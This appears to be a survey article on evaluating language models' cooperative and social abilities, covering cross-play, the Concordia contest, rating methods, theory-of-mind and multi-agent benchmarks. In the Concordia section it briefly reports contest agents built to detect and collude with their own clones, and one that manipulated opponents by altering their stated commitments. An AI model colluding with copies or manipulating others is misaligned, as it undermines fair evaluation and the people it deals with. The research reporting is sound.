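| Overcooked V2, same layout | GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 |
| Yokai, a cooperative card game | Reinforcement learning in self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Yokai | Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

In both games, a self-play leaderboard would rank the wrong agent first. The older agents score higher in self-play but do far worse with a partner from another training run.

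Some gaps between self-play and cross-play remain. Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play but 120 in cross-play on a layout where the players have to form a convention during the game. It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from the models, because Hayler and colleagues found large gaps with older models that wrote their programs in one go, and Chirra and colleagues changed both the models and the procedure. They report that the programs also work across model families, but describe success between runs of the same model as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers.

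Self-play can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the task. *Do LLMs Beat Nash* (2026) reports that two copies of a model tend to do well when they need to choose the same action and badly when they need to choose different ones, like two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor. Mixing models doesn't always make scores collapse. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams of Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 and teams of o4-mini scored 11.3. Teams with one Grok player and the rest o4-mini scored between the two, though this evidence is preliminary.

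### What one different partner can do

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a mixed-motive game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a known probability of a catastrophe that wipes out everyone's remaining units. An equal share of the 120 units is 20 per player, or 2 per round.

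Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents paid almost exactly this and reached the target in every game. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically paid 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 5 × 20 + 9 × 2 = 118. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tends to pay slightly more than its share, could still reach the target with Qwen as the sixth player. Groups of six Qwen agents reached the target in 2% of games, but five Qwen agents usually succeeded when the sixth player was Grok 4.20, which pays far too much.

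Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's perfect self-play record is also weak evidence that it responds to its situation, because an agent that always pays 2 would have the same record. The model also paid its share when the chance of catastrophe was zero and paying could help nobody. Huynh and colleagues therefore placed each model with scripted partners that always paid the same amount. For four of the five models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what the model paid, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for an agent that always made the best response.

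Scoring individual payoffs does not solve the problem, because it would reward the low contributions that made so many of these mixed groups fail. Unless catastrophe is certain, the player who contributes least in a group has the highest expected payoff there, whether or not the group reaches the target.

### The Concordia protocol

Melting Pot, an earlier benchmark, tested reinforcement-learning agents in mixed-motive games with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to language agents. Concordia is a text simulator in which a language model, the Game Master, determines the result of each agent's proposed action.

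The protocol separates the environment from the other agents, while most benchmarks combine the two. The environment, called the *substrate*, determines what each player can see and do and how actions change the situation. The other agents, called the *background population*, follow strategies that the designers chose. A scenario combines a substrate, a background strategy and one of two modes.

- In resident mode, copies of the focal agent are the majority and background agents the minority. If the background agents cooperate, the test is whether cooperation stays stable. If they do not, it is whether the majority can withstand them.
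- In visitor mode, background agents are the majority and the focal agent is a newcomer. With cooperative partners, it has to recognise the local customs and adapt to them.

Resident mode is thus partly a self-play test. Some contest entrants tried to exploit this. One built an agent to detect and cooperate with its own clones, and another built one that switched strategy depending on whether it seemed to be among "colluders". These two agents finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first round, so the idea brought no obvious advantage.

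The protocol also hides the final scenarios and background partners until entrants have submitted their agents, so that entrants can't fit an agent to particular partners. However, the final scenarios were variations on the five substrates that entrants had practised on, with different times, places and numbers of players. They tested whether an agent could handle new versions of a familiar problem, which is easier than handling a new kind of problem.

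### The 2024 contest

Smith and colleagues ran the contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 25 teams submitted final agents for five environments:

- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, though a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- **State Formation:** two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their leaders must keep their own villagers on side.
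- **Labor Collective Action:** workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning wages.
- **Reality Show:** contestants talk and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams supplied only the harness. This kept richer teams from buying an advantage, but it means the contest compared harnesses. Since Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, the scores are also weak evidence of what current models can do.

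In the first round, the organisers tested each entry with background players in 14 new scenarios and ranked the entries by Elo rating, a number that rises when an agent beats strong rivals. The leading entries then played each other. The paper gives the number that went through as five in some places and six in others, but its results show that the final included the top five entries from the first round plus the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent.

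| Agent | First-round Elo | Final Elo |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

Only the order within each column is meaningful, because the columns' ratings come from different sets of opponents. The first-round leader finished last in the final, behind a baseline that had ranked 16th in the first round. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had ranked fourth. Chance may have contributed, since the first-round leader was only 26 points ahead of fifth place, which corresponds to a 54% probability of beating it.

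The head-to-head results suggest that the change of partners also mattered. Smith and colleagues counted how many rivals each agent beat. In2ai_megamind beat all 25 in the first round, where agents faced the organisers' players. In the final, where the entries faced each other, it lost to three agents it had beaten before.

To compare scores across scenarios, Smith and colleagues rescaled them so that 0 was the theoretical minimum and 1 the theoretical maximum. The mean was 0.426 (standard error 0.005). The theoretical maximum may be out of reach with a stubborn partner, so this mean should not be read as 43% of perfect cooperation. Only five entries did significantly better than the baseline. Average scores varied widely between scenarios, approaching 0.9 in one.

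Before the contest, the organisers tagged each scenario with the skills they expected it to need. Each of the tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and norm enforcement (discouraging antisocial behaviour) was associated with a score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. In a separate model of the agents' abilities, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the worst agents were weak at norm enforcement.

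Smith and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the benchmark tests the intended skills. This is plausible, but 14 scenarios provide little data for separating the effects of eight overlapping tags, and a scenario tagged "persuasion" may be hard for some other reason. Several entrants also reported much higher scores in the practice phase, so overfitting to the practice scenarios may explain some of the lower scores.

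### Who decides what counts as cooperation?

The protocol defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains with many kinds of partners. The designers first divide the possible strategies in each substrate into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. The score then depends on the share of agents that play cooperative strategies together. This avoids having to compare one person's welfare with another's, but only because the designers have already decided whose gains matter.

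In the labour scenario, for example, striking together is the cooperative choice and continuing to work is the defection. The story also includes the boss, who pays higher wages if the strike succeeds. A price-fixing cartel has the same structure, since each member is tempted to break an agreement that benefits them all, but few people would want an agent that is good at running one. A high score in such a scenario is evidence that an agent can sustain joint action, but not that the action benefits everyone affected.

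The contest also assumed that an agent in these scenarios could do well only by cooperating, so a language model scored each agent on its individual return. But some of the final scenarios deliberately included uncooperative partners, and an agent may get a good return with them by refusing to cooperate. One entrant also described an agent that manipulated opponents by repeating and altering what they had said they would do. Such an agent could get a good return without being cooperative in any ordinary sense. In a survey after the contest, entrants said that the metrics, including Elo, sometimes did not match intuitive notions of cooperation.

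The designers based the background players on their own intuitions about common human behaviour, such as naive altruism or stubbornness. Chirra and colleagues point out that partners can be diverse and held out from training without resembling the ones an agent will meet in the real world.

### How Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings work

A raw win rate depends on the strength of the opponents, and a rating is meant to correct for this. If agents *i* and *j* have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the probability that *i* beats *j* is

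P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The Bradley-Terry model is the same equation in another form. If each agent has a strength s = 10^(R/400), then

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Elo and Bradley-Terry usually differ in how they compute ratings. A traditional Elo system updates each player's rating after each game in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games at once to find the ratings that make the results most likely, which, as *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains, is a form of logistic regression. Both work even if many pairs have never played each other.

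The correction can work well. He and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to 18 competitive games and then checked how well the ratings predicted win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents. The actual win rate was within 2 percentage points of the prediction in 21 of 25 comparisons. Refitting a model's rating against only one group of opponents changed it by 8 rating points on average. This suggests that the ratings depend little on which opponents a model faces, at least for ten models of very different strength. But the check pooled all 18 games, so opposite errors in individual games could have cancelled out.

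The equation assumes that one number per agent is enough to predict every win rate, so two agents' results against a third determine how they should do against each other. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The agents have a clear order, but no set of ratings fits all three win rates. The odds in the first two pairings are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 and 0.52/0.48 = 1.08. The model multiplies them to get odds of 1.32 for A against C, which is a win rate of 57%, far below the actual 90%.

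Cycles among agents are a worse problem. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, then every agent wins 50% of its games on average. All three get the same rating, so the model predicts an even match in each pairing. Suppose we then add B′, a copy of B that wins half its games against B.

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
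| A | – | 80% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 20% | – | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| B′ | 20% | 50% | – | 80% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 20% | 20% | – | 40% |

A now leads and C is last, although no agent has changed. A Bradley-Terry fit to these results puts A about 106 points above C and predicts that A will beat C 65% of the time, but C beats A 80% of the time. As the number of copies grows, A's average approaches 80% and C's approaches 20%.

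It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games tend to have a consistent order even when the odds don't combine as Elo assumes, but it also cites cycles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II. Near-copies are easy to find, because developers often release several versions of a model. The Concordia Contest banned multiple entries by the same person, but all its agents ran on Gemma 2, so separate entries may still have behaved similarly.

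### Remedies, and what they leave unsolved

A balanced schedule keeps an agent from benefiting from an easy draw. He and colleagues had each pair of models meet equally often in the two-player and two-team games of their tournament, and each model played both sides in the team games. But a copy can still change the ranking under a balanced schedule, as it does in the table above, where every agent meets every other agent equally often.

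He and colleagues also added a player that chose its moves at random and fixed its rating at 1000 as a reference point, so readers can see whether a model is better than random play. But the random player's own results depend on the other players, and this reference point can't show which of two good agents is better.

Another approach, Copeland's method, is to count how many opponents an agent beats and ignore the margins. This can change the ranking. An agent that wins 95%, 95% and 45% of its games against three opponents has a higher average than one that wins 55% against each, but it beats fewer of them. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents for a card game, counting total wins and counting opponents beaten put different agents first. Copeland's method doesn't solve the problem of copies either. In the cycle, each agent has one win. After B′ joins, A has two, B and B′ have one and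 a half each (counting their draw as half), and C still has one.

When each task is treated as a voter that ranks the agents, some voting rules ignore copied agents. But according to *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), a copied task still counts as an extra vote. If half of a benchmark's scenarios were slight variations on haggling, good hagglers would rise in the ranking. The choice of voting rule can also change an agent's rank considerably. The eventual Concordia winner was 2nd, 4th, 8th or 13th in the first round, depending on the rule.

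*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes multidimensional Elo, which gives each agent a rating plus a list of numbers that describe its place in any cycles. The extra numbers improve predictions because they can show that C beats A even though A has the higher rating. But a single ranking still has to use the ratings alone, which copies of an agent can still distort.

Ratings based on game theory do the most to reduce a score's dependence on the choice of partners. They weight opponents by an equilibrium, a mix of agents such that no one could do better by fielding a different agent. In the cycle, the mix is one third each of A, B and C. When B′ joins, B and B′ share B's third. If a match against oneself counts as 50%, A's score against the mix is (50 + 80 + 20)/3 = 50%, the same as before B′ joined, and the scores of B and C don't change either. Earlier methods guaranteed this stability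 only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* extends the idea to games with many players and mixed motives.

These ratings need much more data. An evaluator would have to test 142,506 different line-ups to get every result of a five-player game among the 26 agents in Concordia's first round, even ignoring seat order. A game can also have several equilibria, and the ratings then depend on the rule for choosing between them.

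Sometimes a rating should count copies of the same agent. If 90% of the sellers in an online marketplace use B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, a buyer's agent will mostly meet B. In that market, A would win about 76% of its negotiations and C about 25%, but their equilibrium ratings would be equal.

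## Do different tests of social ability agree with one another?

Social ability may not be a single trait, so a model that does well on theory-of-mind questions may not do well in games and role-plays. In the bargaining study by Zhang and colleagues, the model that best estimated its partner's hidden traits came only ninth in the gains it extracted. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that the problem is general. They say most theory-of-mind benchmarks test whether a model can predict what others will do, when they should test whether it adapts its own behaviour to them.

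### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind. Suppose that a partner takes the actions a₁, …, a_T over T rounds, and the model predicts â₁, …, â_T. The literal loss is

L_literal = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

where φ picks out what to compare, such as the actions themselves or the goals behind them, and D measures how far apart the two are. In their experiments, it is simply the percentage of wrong predictions.

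*Functional* theory of mind is the ability to respond well to a particular partner. If the agent earns r_t in round t, and the best possible strategy against this partner would earn r*_t, the functional regret is

Δ_functional = Σ (r*_t − r_t), summed over rounds 1 to T

An agent that adapts perfectly has a regret of zero.

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always plays the same move, say rock. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Always playing paper would earn 100 points, while choosing at random would earn about 0, for a regret (the shortfall from the best possible score) of 1 per round. Llama-2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971 per round, so it earned only about 3 points. It would have earned about 95 by always playing the move that beats its own prediction. A simple program that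 keeps a table of past results earned about 92.

The researchers asked for the prediction and the move in separate prompts, so the model could give one answer without using the other. But telling Llama-3 70B in the prompt what its partner was about to play did not fully solve the problem. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, nearly three times that of the table-based program, which had to learn the partner's habit from scratch.

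Even for one model playing one game, the prediction score depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the prediction. Mixtral, another open model, predicted 96.7% of moves correctly when they read the prediction from its next-word probabilities, 59.6% when it answered a question, and 33.5% when it reasoned step by step first. Random guessing among three moves would score about the same as the last figure.

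One objection is that game theory recommends playing all three moves equally often, because no opponent can exploit that strategy. Riemer and colleagues reply that it suits the worst possible opponent, not a partner that plays rock 100 times in a row. They also concede that prediction may be enough for an agent that only advises a person.

A more serious limit is that beating this partner requires no insight into a mind, since the table-based program does it by counting. So although high regret is good evidence that a model fails to adapt, low regret is much weaker evidence that it has theory of mind in the ordinary sense. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by what an agent achieves, not how it achieves it.

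### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and later models behave differently. Riemer and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and found that it played better than it predicted. Its regret against a one-move partner was 0.074 per round, slightly lower than the program's 0.083, although it predicted only 63.7% of the moves. If it had followed its predictions, its regret would have risen to 0.544. A test of prediction alone would therefore have overrated Llama-2 and underrated this model.

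The reasoning model was less reliable with a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on what the agent did before. Its regret rose to 0.906 per round in rock-paper-scissors and 4.789 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the program's regret was 0.248. The model did very well in a third game, Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested models from 2025 against more sophisticated opponents. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that reasoned at one of three depths, from learning the player's habits to anticipating what the player expects. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and scored higher than the human participants.

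In their other game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The model was the employee for 150 rounds, and the employer was a program that adapted to it. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Older models earned much less, unless they were prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Model | Payoff, ordinary prompt | Payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
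|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |

The prompt may have helped GPT-4.1 by reminding it to use predictions it could already make. It must have helped Gemini in some other way, because Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Across the models and the human group, those that changed their choice more often also earned more, so the prompt may have made the models harder to anticipate.

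*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates these possibilities more cleanly. It uses a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places, in which the seeker tries to match the opponent's choice and the hider tries to avoid it. The opponents are programs with known rules, so the researchers know in every round what the opponent believes about the player and how likely the opponent is to choose each place.

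GPT-5.4 chose the best reply in 66.7% of decisions, and in 96.3% when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true belief. When it had to infer the belief from past rounds, its mean squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The samples were small, with 54 decisions per condition in one test and 24 matches in the other. Still, GPT-5.4 seems to have the opposite weakness from Llama-2, using information about its opponent well but struggling to infer it.

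A model can get better at a game and still predict its opponent poorly. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose good moves, and its results improved in both roles. Its forecasts of the opponent also improved, but their error was still 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always guessing 50%.

A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, lists three possible causes of a gap between knowing and doing. A model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unless asked, or may represent other people's beliefs internally without those representations affecting its choice of action. They think the success of prompts that ask for a prediction supports the second explanation. The Gemini result is a reason for caution about that inference. Van Duijn and colleagues propose altering a model's internal representation of a partner's beliefs in the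 middle of a game such as Hanabi to see whether its play changes. They know of no one who has done this.

### Choosing the right words and reaching the goal

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SOCIALEVAL*, similarly distinguish interpersonal skill from reaching a goal. They hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories in Chinese, which they also translated into English. The model plays the protagonist, who might be trying to escape a bully. At each turning point, it chooses from about two lines of dialogue, which determines what happens next. The average story has 5.5 turning points and nine or ten plot lines, of which one or two reach the goal.

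The skill score comes from 2,493 multiple-choice items based on the same stories. In each item, the model picks the line of dialogue that shows one of 32 abilities, such as persuasion. Of 19 models, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on goals in both languages and at or near the top on skill.

| | Goals reached, Chinese | Goals reached, English | Skill, Chinese | Skill, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.1% | 45.7% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
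| Average person | 61.8% | 55.2% | 80.2% | 79.1% |

The model nearly matched people on skill but was far behind on goals. A single ability could produce much of this contrast, without another gap between knowing and doing. The skill items test it once, but a story requires several good choices in a row, so small differences compound. In Chinese, people's skill score is 3.3% higher than the model's. If an agent's chance of choosing well at each turning point is proportional to its skill score, people should reach the goal 20% more often over 5.5 choices (1.033^5.5 ≈ 1.20). They actually reached it 31% more often. In English, the same calculation predicts 30%, and the actual figure is 21%.

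The goal and skill scores also rank models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the 19 models' published Chinese results. The correlation is inflated because models as different as Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1 are easy to rank, but a developer comparing models would still learn much the same thing from either score.

People and models differed more in which goals they reached. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 54.3% of the stories about helping or cooperating but only 28.0% of those about tricking or fighting someone, while people succeeded in 64.9% and 51.3%. Chen and colleagues found that models preferred friendly lines even when these led to failure. A model may recognise the line that would trick the other character and still not choose it, so the goal score reflects disposition as well as ability. The evidence is also thin, with only 20 stories of this kind and 20 graduate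 students who each played 14 stories.

The benchmark is also limited because it often makes models choose among lines unlike those they would write themselves. When five of the models wrote the protagonist's next line, annotators found a similar line among the options only 67% of the time in Chinese and 60% in English.

### Twenty-two games with the same ten models

Games scored by their own rules need neither a judge nor a list of permitted lines, but earlier collections of such games have gaps that matter for social ability. He and colleagues count 11 games for more than two players in TextArena but only one with secret teams. MAgIC tests both sides of its hidden-role games, but only with GPT-4 as the opponent. SocialGym, He and colleagues' own collection, has 16 games for more than two players and six with secret teams.

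The 22 games fall into five families:

- **Normal-form games** are short games of simultaneous choice, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors.
- **Economic games** involve dividing or trading resources, as in Bargaining and the card-trading game Bohnanza.
- **Bluffing games**, such as Liar's Dice, give each player private information but no secret team.
- **Hidden-role games**, such as Werewolves, have a majority that must find a secret minority.
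- **Social strategy games**, such as Survivor, depend on alliances and votes.

He and colleagues ran their balanced tournament with GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open Gemma and Qwen models. Over 4,588 episodes, every model played every role in every game, and the player or team with the higher score won.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o had the highest overall ratings, but no model led every game. The order of the other models changed from one family of games to another. Gemma3-4B was seventh overall but second in the normal-form games and third in the bluffing games, where the much larger Gemma3-27B was last. In the economic games, only GPT-5-mini was clearly better than the other models.

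Ratings also differed between the two sides of Resistance, a hidden-role game in which secret spies try to get onto teams and sabotage their missions. GPT-5-mini had the best rating on the Resistance side (1296) but ranked in the middle as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B had the worst rating on the Resistance side (603), but its spy rating (1050) was close to GPT-5-mini's. Averaging the two sides would hide that GPT-5-mini can find spies and Qwen2.5-3B can't.

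Across the six hidden-role games, a model's two ratings differed by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases. The rules explain part of this. In Chameleon, for example, the minority side has a 200-point advantage even when everyone plays at random. But Resistance is balanced under random play, so the gaps there come from the models.

### Are the different rankings just noise?

A family with few games could produce a different ranking by chance. He and colleagues checked this by dividing each family's episodes into random halves, ranking the models on each half and correlating the two rankings. They repeated this and took the median. Half the data gives a noisier ranking than all of it, so they corrected the result with the Spearman–Brown formula:

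R = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves, and R is the estimated reliability of the full ranking. For the normal-form games, r is 0.80, so R is 1.60/1.80 = 0.89.

If a family's ranking were only the overall ranking plus noise, the two rankings would correlate at about √R. A much lower correlation means the family orders the models differently for reasons other than noise. The last column of the table compares the typical model with a player that picks legal moves at random.

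| Family | Games in the rating | Reliability (R) | Expected correlation (√R) | Actual correlation with overall ranking | Median lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | 4 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Economic | 2 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 99 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 32 |
| Hidden-role | 6 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 205 |
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 121 |

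The correlations for the normal-form, economic and bluffing games are far below their expected values, so noise probably doesn't explain the gap. The expected values are only approximate, since the correlation for the social strategy games is higher than expected. The overall ranking includes each family's own games, which raises all the actual correlations. This matters most for the hidden-role games, which supply 43% of the episodes.

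Because both halves contain the same games, the check shows only that another tournament with the same four bluffing games would probably rank the models similarly. It does not show that four different bluffing games would do the same.

### What the scores correlate with

He and colleagues compared their results with those from external tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA cover general knowledge and reasoning. FANToM asks what the characters in a conversation know and believe, and PrivacyLens tests whether a model recognises when it should not share private information.

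They also used rule-based measures of secret keeping in two games. In Chameleon, everyone except the Chameleon knows a secret word and must hint at it without giving it away. The measure is how often a model avoids using the word itself as its clue. In Spyfall, the measure is how often the players who know a secret location avoid naming it in front of the spy.

| SocialGym measure | MMLU-Pro and GPQA | FANToM | PrivacyLens |
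|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0.79 and 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Normal-form rating | 0.56 and 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Secret keeping in Chameleon | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Secret keeping in Spyfall | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The overall rating has good convergent evidence because it tracks ToMBench (0.89) and FANToM. It has hardly any discriminant evidence because it tracks the general knowledge tests almost as closely. A model could have a high rating because it understands other players or because it is better all round.

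Secret-keeping scores look much better on both counts, since they correlate strongly with tests of theory of mind and privacy and only weakly with tests of general knowledge. The LLM judge's scores for secret keeping showed the same pattern. Secret keeping also seems to differ from winning, because the overall rating barely correlates with PrivacyLens scores.

However, these correlations are imprecise because they are based on only ten models. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.47 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.85, and −0.18 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.51. The data are compatible with a large difference between the two correlations or with none.

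The ten models are also not independent, because they come from only three developers. All six GPT and Gemma models scored higher on FANToM than all four Qwen models. All four Qwen models regularly named the secret location in Spyfall, while only two of the other six did. Any difference between Qwen and the rest, such as in training data, could therefore produce much of the correlation, even if keeping a secret does not depend on the ability that FANToM tests. A convincing study would need many more models, including some stronger than GPT-5-mini, the best of these ten, and would look for the same pattern among each developer's models.

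The result also depends on how one defines a leak. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as their clue in Chameleon, but they named it in the discussion afterwards in 70% and 96% of their games, usually while explaining why the clues fitted. A caught Chameleon can still win by guessing the word, and it guessed correctly in 63% of games when someone had named the word and 15% when nobody had. These two models would score much worse at keeping secrets if the measure covered the whole game. However, the prompt didn't warn players that the Chameleon could read the discussion.

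ConfAIde, another privacy test, gave different results from PrivacyLens. Its scores had a correlation with secret keeping of −0.32 in Chameleon and 0.09 in Spyfall. He and colleagues traced this to ConfAIde's grader, which counts any mention of the person with the secret as a leak. Two Gemma models often named that person outside the reply they proposed, for example when explaining how the reply protected that person. When the researchers graded only the reply, the correlations rose to 0.37 and 0.73. The correction is sensible, but they made it after seeing the surprising result, so it needs confirmation on other models.

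### Several abilities, or games that measure something else?

He et al. conclude that each game tests a different ability, but some of the games may not measure social ability at all. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, is a good test of these two explanations because it came last overall but first in three games.

In the Minority Game, five players each try to pick the less popular of two options. Random play is an equilibrium, so no strategy can beat it by much, and finishing first is weak evidence of skill.

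Another was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants carry goods past a sheriff who may inspect their bags or accept a bribe. Qwen3-1.7B hardly ever smuggled. As sheriff, it inspected 84% of bags that came with a bribe and 79% of the others, so bribes barely affected its decisions. Inspecting most bags works well because 85% of the bribed bags contained contraband. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bribed bags. Taking the bribe usually earned it more gold than an inspection would have, but the smuggler gained even more, and the game ranks players by gold.

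Qwen3-1.7B's strangest win is in Insider, where players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word and then try to identify the one player who knew it all along. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that the Insider usually had to say the word, which gave the Insider away. One player then made an accusation, and the others copied it word for word. Qwen3-1.7B caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so they couldn't identify the Insider by who said it.

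None of these wins is good evidence of a social ability that the larger models lack. The tasks lack what Zhu and colleagues call task validity.

The scores also suggest that some games measure something else. The median model beat random play by only 10 points in the normal-form games, compared with 32 points in the bluffing games. The games' high reliability shows that the models have stable habits, but these may not be skills, as with the fixed 30% concession rule in bargaining.

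The scoring also rewards beating the other player, which is not always what people mean by social intelligence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that betrays a cooperative partner wins, while two agents that cooperate throughout only tie. In Bargaining, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. Someone who wants an agent to earn as much as possible might well prefer GPT-5-mini's approach, because a rejected offer leaves both sides with nothing. Four of the games that most depend on cooperation or coordination don't count towards the overall rating.

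Formatting errors also contribute. The game software could not use 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's replies as written, compared with 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's, and these errors count against the model.

The hidden-role games more plausibly measure something social. Models beat random play by a wide margin, and the results depend on what players say to each other. When He and colleagues removed the discussion from Werewolves, the win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers fell from 96% to 30%. Giving each player a private turn to reason instead didn't help, so the benefit came from talking rather than from extra thinking. However, a single model filled every seat on a team, so it is unclear how well GPT-5-mini would do with unfamiliar team-mates.

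The evidence that social ability consists of several separate abilities is therefore strongest where it doesn't depend on odd rules, as in the difference between how well models find spies and how well they play one. General ability matters even there. No model won every game, but GPT-5-mini had the highest rating in all five game families.

A better way to test whether an ability such as bluffing is separate from others would be to write new bluffing games and see whether they rank models in the same order as the old ones. The closest existing evidence is an experiment on whether lessons from one game help in another. GPT-5-mini played ten games against itself, wrote a strategy guide and then played with the guide in its prompt. Across three hidden-role games, a guide based on the same game raised its rating by 51 points on average (95% confidence interval 16 to 90), with most of the gain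 coming from Werewolves. Guides based on other games changed its rating by −13 points (−51 to 24). This fits the idea that much of what a model learns about a social game is specific to that game, although written advice may just be a poor way to pass on a general skill.

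## Does a good team result show that the agents coordinated?

A team of language agents can pass a test without coordinating. Suppose a planner, a programmer and a reviewer have to fix a software bug. The team could still pass if the programmer didn't need the plan, if the reviewer did nearly all the work by rewriting the code instead of reviewing it, or if each agent made its own attempt and one got lucky.

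*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that much of the research on teams of language models uses the terms of an older field, multi-agent systems, but not its principles. Wooldridge's *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* says this field began with the idea of a team of experts in different areas solving a problem that none of them could solve alone. La Malfa and colleagues say that in many language-model systems, designers script the cooperation in advance, agents take turns in a fixed order, and researchers report "emergent" behaviour from anecdotes. They also point out that many of these systems are really ensembles, in which several copies of a model answer the same question and the most common answer is chosen.

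Some of their case is out of date. They say that language models consistently struggle to infer what other agents believe and intend, but in the experiments by Sohail and colleagues, GPT-5 adapted to its opponents and scored higher than people did. Whether agents that take turns count as a "multi-agent system" is partly a question of terminology. The point about ensembles matters more for benchmarks, because an ensemble can raise a team's score even when its agents don't coordinate.

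### What could one agent do with the same compute?

A team usually uses more compute than one agent, and extra compute often helps on its own. Suppose that an agent fixes 30% of bugs on its first attempt. If three copies try independently, and a set of tests picks out any fix that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.30)³ = 0.657

A three-agent team that fixes 50% of the bugs does much better than the single agent but worse than three separate attempts. Voting can also raise a team's score without coordination, though by less. If three copies independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being correct, the majority is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), even though the copies never communicate.

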